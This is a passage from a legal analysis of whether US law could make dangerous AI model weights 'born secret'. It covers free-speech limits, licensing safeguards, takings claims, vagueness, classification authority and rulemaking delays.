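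Judges would probably apply intermediate scrutiny if the government justified the ban by arguing that an online service exposes the weights to thieves. They would be more likely to apply strict scrutiny if the government justified it by the content of the model's answers. A complete ban looks vulnerable under both standards, because it would stop customers from getting help with contracts, homework and medical questions in order to suppress a small number of dangerous answers, when the government could have required a filter for those answers instead.

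*TikTok* doesn't support a complete ban, because the law in that case let the app keep running if its owner sold it. A statute that let a company keep selling a filtered version of its model would be closer to that precedent. *Holder* would support a law against knowingly giving weapons help to a listed terrorist group through a chatbot, but the court stressed that the activists in that case were working directly with such groups, which a company serving millions of strangers isn't doing.

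### Forbidding a paper about a capability

Suppose a university team finds that a model helps experienced biologists plan a dangerous experiment. If Congress had made the capability itself a secret, the team could not report the result. The government would be restricting ordinary scientific writing because of its content. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat this as a classic prior restraint, which is presumed unconstitutional unless the government passes the "direct, immediate, and irreparable" test. They add that research in a company might get somewhat less protection than research in a university.

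A court's ruling would probably depend on what the paper contained. If it printed the model's working instructions for a weapon, it would resemble Morland's article, and the government would have a reasonable chance of stopping it. A paper that reported only scores would be hard to suppress. Warren granted the injunction partly because he thought people could debate nuclear policy without technical details, but they could hardly debate a law on dangerous models without knowing whether the models are dangerous.

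*Holder* gives the government little support for restricting such papers, because the justices emphasised that the activists remained free to speak and write independently about the group, and a published paper is independent speech in that sense. *TikTok* gives even less support, because a ban on reporting test results is clearly related to content.

Congress might try to avoid a prior restraint by punishing authors after they publish instead of seeking injunctions, as section 224 of the Atomic Energy Act does for Restricted Data. This would change the legal doctrine more than the outcome, because the Supreme Court has generally required an interest "of the highest order" before the government can punish people for publishing truthful information of public concern that they obtained lawfully. An author who must wait for officials to declassify a result before publishing it also needs a licence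 in practice.

Employees with clearances would have much weaker protection than the university team. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review and awarded the government the profits from his book, although the government conceded that the book contained no classified information. Under a born-secret regime for AI, hundreds of researchers might have to sign similar promises to keep their jobs. They could argue that, unlike Snepp, they did not choose to join an intelligence agency, but no court has had to decide whether that matters.

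### Safeguards for a licensing rule

Courts look closely at the procedure when the government requires people to get permission before they speak. The main case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, deliberately showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that the film would have passed, but the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the state's procedures gave applicants too little protection.

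The court required that any restraint before a judge rules be brief and for a fixed time, that the applicant get a prompt decision from a judge, and that the censor go to court and prove its case. Other rulings also require clear standards, so that officials can't refuse whomever they like.

The Ninth Circuit applied these requirements to the encryption rules. The Commerce Department had 90 days to decide on an application or send it to the President, who had no deadline. Internal appeals had to finish "within a reasonable time", and courts could not review the final decision. The table compares those rules with the Atomic Energy Act and its regulations.

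| Safeguard | Encryption export rules | Born-secret rule for nuclear information |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | Missing. Officials decided case by case whether an export suited national security and foreign policy | Partial. The Act defines the subject, but the detailed guides are restricted |
| Prompt decision | Missing once an application reached the President | Missing. Declassification has no deadline |
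| Court review | Missing | Available if the government sues or prosecutes. The Act gives the creator no special route of their own |
| Burden on the government | Missing | Present for an injunction, but secrecy applies before anyone goes to court |

The last row shows the most serious difficulty for a born-secret law. *Freedman* lets the government delay speech briefly while it makes its case to a judge, but born-secret classification bars disclosure from the start and until officials choose to allow it. Congress could add deadlines and appeals to such a law, but it couldn't put the burden on the government from the first day without giving up automatic secrecy.

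Mark and Scher are fairly confident that a licensing system would satisfy the courts, because its procedures would protect developers. Whether they are right depends entirely on the procedures, since the encryption rules had an application process and a deadline and still failed.

A government lawyer might argue that the safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland* aren't required. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a licensing scheme doesn't need them if it doesn't depend on the content of speech. The argument for omitting the safeguards is even stronger if weights aren't speech at all.

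Vagle would include First Amendment protections in any licensing regime for weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This seems wiser than leaving them out, because the Supreme Court may soon change the law on code, and a statute that assumes weights are unprotected could be struck down after companies had spent years complying with it. Deadlines and court hearings would burden the government little by comparison, and they would protect the people with the strongest claims, such as researchers who publish small models with their papers.

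A statute along these lines could have separate rules for storing a model and publishing it. A duty to store weights securely does not stop anyone from speaking, so it could begin when the model is created and last as long as the model is dangerous. The ban on publication could begin when a developer gives notice of a planned release and last perhaps 30 days. Officials would have to ask a judge for a longer ban, as Inman proposed for cryptography, and show with test results that the model gives significantly more uplift than anything already public.

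The hearing would have to be partly secret, because test results that prove uplift may help someone build a weapon. American courts can hold such hearings. A special court has reviewed secret applications for foreign intelligence surveillance since 1978, although it usually hears only the government's side. In the Progressive case, the magazine's lawyers got clearances to read the secret filings, but they weren't allowed to discuss them with the editors they represented.

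A judge would also have to choose between experts. Warren heard from famous physicists on both sides and couldn't easily tell who was right about what was already public, so he asked which mistake would be worse. A judge facing a disputed uplift test might do the same, and the government would then nearly always win. Congress could reduce that risk by giving the court its own scientists with security clearances, who could run the model themselves.

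## Property rights, fair notice and the need for a new statute

Even if a born-secret law for model weights survived a First Amendment challenge, a company could argue that secrecy takes its property without payment, or that nobody could tell in advance which models the law covered. If officials tried to impose secrecy without a new law, the company could argue that they had no power to do so.

### Whether secrecy takes property

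The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". The clearest takings are seizures. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), for example, the Supreme Court ruled for raisin growers who challenged a federal programme that required them to hand over part of their crop.

Rules that leave owners in possession are harder to challenge. Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the government must normally pay if a rule destroys all the economic value of a piece of land. In other cases, judges usually apply the test from *Penn Central* (1978) and consider how much the rule costs the owner, how far it upsets the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of action the government took.

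In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets protected by state law can also be property. Monsanto, a chemical company, had objected when the Environmental Protection Agency used its pesticide data to assess rivals' applications. But the company had a possible claim only for data it submitted between October 1972 and September 1978, because in the other years it had known that the agency might use or disclose what it sent.

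Unpublished weights would probably count as property under this ruling, since companies guard them and profit because rivals don't have them. But Monsanto feared losing its secret, whereas a born-secret law would protect the secret and stop the developer from selling its use. A developer that had already published its weights would have a much weaker claim, because a file that anyone can download isn't a trade secret.

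The closest nuclear precedent concerns a reprocessing plant in Barnwell, South Carolina, meant to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, filed in 1988, Allied-General Nuclear Services got a construction permit in December 1970 and began building two months later. In 1977 President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely because he feared that foreign governments would use the plutonium in weapons, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped its licensing proceedings. The owners sued for compensation.

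The plant's owners lost in the Federal Circuit in 1988. The judges held that nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public. They also held that the owners had built the plant knowing that they needed a licence and that the commission could refuse it on defence grounds. Officials had encouraged them to build but had never promised a licence.

The licence argument would help the government only against companies that trained their models after a born-secret law passed. The public safety argument is weaker than it was in 1988, because the Supreme Court has since held in *Lucas* that legislators can't avoid paying for land they have made worthless just by declaring its use harmful.

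### What the Atomic Energy Act pays for

The Atomic Energy Act bars patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons. It revoked existing patents on such inventions and promised their owners just compensation. Officials can also make the owner of an important civilian nuclear patent license it to others for a reasonable royalty. Some inventors who qualify for neither payment can apply for an award. Officials weigh the invention's usefulness, novelty and importance, and may consider what it cost to develop.

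These payments have been small compared with the sums involved in AI. In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission paid $300,000 for rights to a method of slowing neutrons that Enrico Fermi and his colleagues had patented in Italy, although their side had sued for $10 million.

None of these provisions clearly compensates someone just for being barred from publishing or selling Restricted Data. The awards come closest, since an inventor can apply for one without a patent. AI companies keep their weights as trade secrets, so a statute that copied only the patent provisions would not compensate them.

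### A claim for a billion-dollar model

Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model, tests show that it is weapons-capable, and the law leaves the government as the only permitted customer. Just compensation normally depends on market value, so the company couldn't claim its $1 billion training cost. If a buyer would have paid $2.5 billion for the model before the restriction, because of the profits expected from public sales, and the government contracts are worth $400 million, the company has lost $2.1 billion, or 84 percent of the model's value.

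Courts have rejected claims for larger losses than that. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ordinance that closed a brickyard, although the owner said the closure cut his land's value from $800,000 to $60,000. The rule in *Lucas* wouldn't help the company, because its loss isn't total. The Court also said in *Lucas* that owners of personal property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless.

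The date of training would probably matter most. If Congress had already passed the law, the government would rely on the Barnwell case, and the company would have little chance. If the company trained the model first, it could argue that it had invested when no statute restricted its sales. The government would reply that it was preventing mass deaths, and that in 1958 the Supreme Court refused to compensate the owners of gold mines closed by a wartime order. The government would probably win, but the company would sue anyway, because even a one-in-four chance of winning would make the claim worth about $525 million.

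The details of the law could change these odds. If secrecy lasted only six months, or the company could sell a version without the weapons knowledge, it would lose less. In 2002 the Supreme Court declined to treat a 32-month freeze on building at Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking, although land keeps its value during a freeze far better than a model does. But if officials moved the weights to a government site and made the company delete its own copies, the situation would be closer to the raisin case, and the government should expect to pay compensation.

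A successful claim wouldn't strike down the law, because the usual remedy is money. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by setting a compensation formula, such as training cost minus what the company can still earn from the model, which would be $600 million in this example. A formula would also make companies more willing to report a dangerous model, but it could reward them for building one. Congress could avoid that by paying only for models trained before the law passed.

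### Knowing what the law forbids

Under the Constitution's due process guarantee, a criminal law is void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it gives police and prosecutors no real standards. Courts are more lenient with business regulation, partly because companies can study the rules and ask the agency what they mean. They are stricter with criminal laws and with laws that burden speech. Courts could apply the stricter approach to a law that made it a crime to publish a model giving "significant uplift."

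A developer might understand such a law and still not know that it covered its model. The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Staples v. United States* (1994). The defendant's rifle could fire automatically, which made it an illegal unregistered machine gun, but he said he hadn't known that it could. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the features that brought the gun under the law. It stressed that many people own guns innocently, which is also true of AI models.

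Requiring a guilty state of mind can also make up for vague wording in a criminal law. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court upheld an Espionage Act offence covering information "relating to the national defense", partly because prosecutors had to prove intent or reason to believe that the information would harm the United States or help a foreign country. Section 224 of the Atomic Energy Act has a similar requirement. But a law that punishes only people who know that their model is dangerous gives developers a reason not to test their models, so it would also need a duty to test, with its own penalty.

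A classified threshold creates a different problem, because a developer could know everything about its model and still not know the rule. The Administrative Procedure Act bars the government from penalising someone under a rule that it should have published in the Federal Register but didn't, unless that person had actual and timely notice. Officials sent the June 2026 export order to Anthropic as an unpublished letter, and according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register. The letter gave Anthropic notice, but other developers couldn't learn from it what would lead to a similar order.

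An official notice would solve both problems. The agency would tell the developer in writing that a particular model was secret, and only what the developer did afterwards could be a crime. The threshold could then stay classified without anyone unknowingly committing a crime. But the criminal law would work much like ordinary classification, with secrecy starting when an official acted.

A statute could keep some duties automatic by making them civil. From the day training ended, any developer whose model passed a published computing threshold would have to store the weights securely and test them or face fines. Prison would be possible only for someone who had received a notice or already knew what the model could do.

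### Why officials can't simply classify weights

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, governs ordinary classification. It lets officials classify only information that the US government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. A weapons-capable model would fall within the order's list of subjects, which includes weapons of mass destruction. A company's privately trained weights would still be ineligible, because the government doesn't own them and they weren't produced by or for it. Regulating the company wouldn't give the government control of the weights either, because the order defines "control" as the authority of the agency that originated the information.

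The President could rewrite the order, but that probably wouldn't be enough. Classification orders bind the government's own staff and people who accept its terms in return for access to classified information. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it. An order that made privately owned model weights secret would face the same objection.

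The government still has two options without Congress. It can classify the results of its own tests, though the weights would remain unclassified. If a company agrees, the government can also pay for a model's training, so that the company produces the weights for the government and officials can classify them.

Mark and Scher found no existing agency that could restrict AI models or research. The Food and Drug Administration can regulate AI in medical devices, and the Federal Aviation Administration can regulate it in aircraft, but neither has power over what AI models can do in general. The National Institute of Standards and Technology writes standards but can't enforce them. Any agency that claimed the power anyway would face the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance.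 Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They think a new statute need not spell out each policy, but must clearly authorise the agency to adopt it.

### The major questions doctrine after the tariff case

The Supreme Court has ruled on the major questions doctrine again since Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), decided in February, it voted six to three to strike down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The justices split into three camps, as The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) explains. Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on the doctrine, and only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined him in that. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary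 reading of the statute was enough. Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented.

The government had argued that the doctrine shouldn't apply to emergencies or foreign affairs. Roberts rejected both exceptions, writing that "emergency powers" tend to "kindle emergencies". That would weaken an administration's case if it tried to classify weights by declaring an emergency. But he rejected the foreign affairs exception on the ground that the Constitution gives the tariff power to Congress alone, and he left open whether the exception might apply to other powers. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Learning Resources and the limits of the foreign affairs paradigm* also describes this part of his reasoning as concerning Congress's tariff power.

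A ban on publishing weights isn't a tax, so the government could argue that the national security exception is still available. Kavanaugh would probably be sympathetic, since he wrote in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) that Congress often intends to give the President wide authority over national security. In the same case, the Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme against the claim that Congress had handed over too much of its power, which should reassure anyone drafting a statute that lets an agency set technical thresholds.

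Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, calls the doctrine's future "far from settled". Even if the Court abandoned it, an administration would still need a statute that could be read to cover private model weights. In *Learning Resources*, three justices voted against the tariffs without using the doctrine.

### Substitutes for a new statute

Three existing laws give the government some power over private technology.

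| Law | What it lets the government do | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Require a licence to send technology abroad or release it to a foreign person | It doesn't govern how Americans store weights, and the rules generally exempt published software |
| IEEPA | Block dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest, after the President declares an emergency | It needs a foreign interest, and it exempts "informational materials", which might include weights |
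| Defense Production Act | Put government orders first, allocate scarce supplies, punish hoarding and demand information | It exists to secure supplies, and weights aren't scarce because anyone who has them can copy them |

The export law is the strongest substitute, mainly because it is fast. Congress exempted it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including public comment and the usual court review, which helps explain how one letter could take effect within hours. But it can't require clearances or secure buildings, or stop an American company from giving model weights to a careless American partner.

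President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on large training runs. Nobody had challenged the requirement in court by the time President Trump rescinded the order, but Mark and Scher think the Act is too risky a basis for restricting models. But the Act's power to demand information could help officials find covered models.

The administration has avoided the question of authority by keeping its framework voluntary. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticises Executive Order 14409 for relying on broad executive discretion and trying to bypass ordinary rulemaking. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at*, thinks the order created a workable structure but should have made the framework mandatory. Her criticism is fair as policy, but the President probably couldn't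 have made the whole framework compulsory without Congress.

### Bills in Congress

Several members of Congress want to fill this gap. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, says no federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong with a powerful model (quoted in thezvi's blog post *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*). She wants outside audits and published safety frameworks that regulators can enforce, which would increase disclosure.

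*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information about AI risks or agree to delay a model. Companies planning a delay would have to notify the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission in writing. The risks include models that could "substantially facilitate" the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, and models whose weights are vulnerable to theft. The amendment would give the government no power to classify or license anything, but its definition of these risks would be a useful starting point for a secrecy law.

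The AI Kill Switch Act's shutdown orders come closer to the power that Mark and Scher say is missing. None of these proposals, as published or described, would make model weights secret.

### Rules slower than models

Even with a clear statute, an agency would need to write rules. Mark and Scher estimate that the White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a significant proposed rule. The public then gets 30 to 60 days to comment, or as many as 180 for a complex rule, and reviewing the final version can take another 90 days. If an agency had submitted a finished draft on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, two full reviews and a 60-day comment period would have lasted until 4 February 2027, not counting the time to answer comments. By 16 July, when the first review could still have been under way, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6, and Chinese companies had released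 GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

Collecting information could take as long. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies. Mark and Scher say this can take up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268, because their total leaves out the budget office's 60-day review. The requirement could still apply even though fewer than ten companies train frontier models, because the budget office's rules presume that questions sent to most of an industry reach at least ten.

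These delays would matter less if the agency wrote one rule setting out the procedure and then decided on individual models by letter, as the Energy Department decides whether a private person's work is Restricted Data. The delays would then mostly affect the first rule and later changes to the screening threshold, which could be frequent because developers keep getting more ability from the same computing power.

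Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from all three procedures. Agencies can already skip public comment for military and foreign affairs functions, or when they have "good cause". In 2004 a federal appeals court accepted a good-cause claim for rules that let officials revoke pilots' certificates on security grounds, even though the rules were issued more than a year after the September 11 attacks. But a district court blocked the Covid mask mandate for public transport partly because it found that the government had misused the exception. An agency would therefore be safer with an explicit exemption.

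Congress could drop the comment period and the White House reviews but still require publication. An agency that issued its rule immediately, published the screening threshold and took comments afterwards would lose little time, and developers would still know when they had to start testing.
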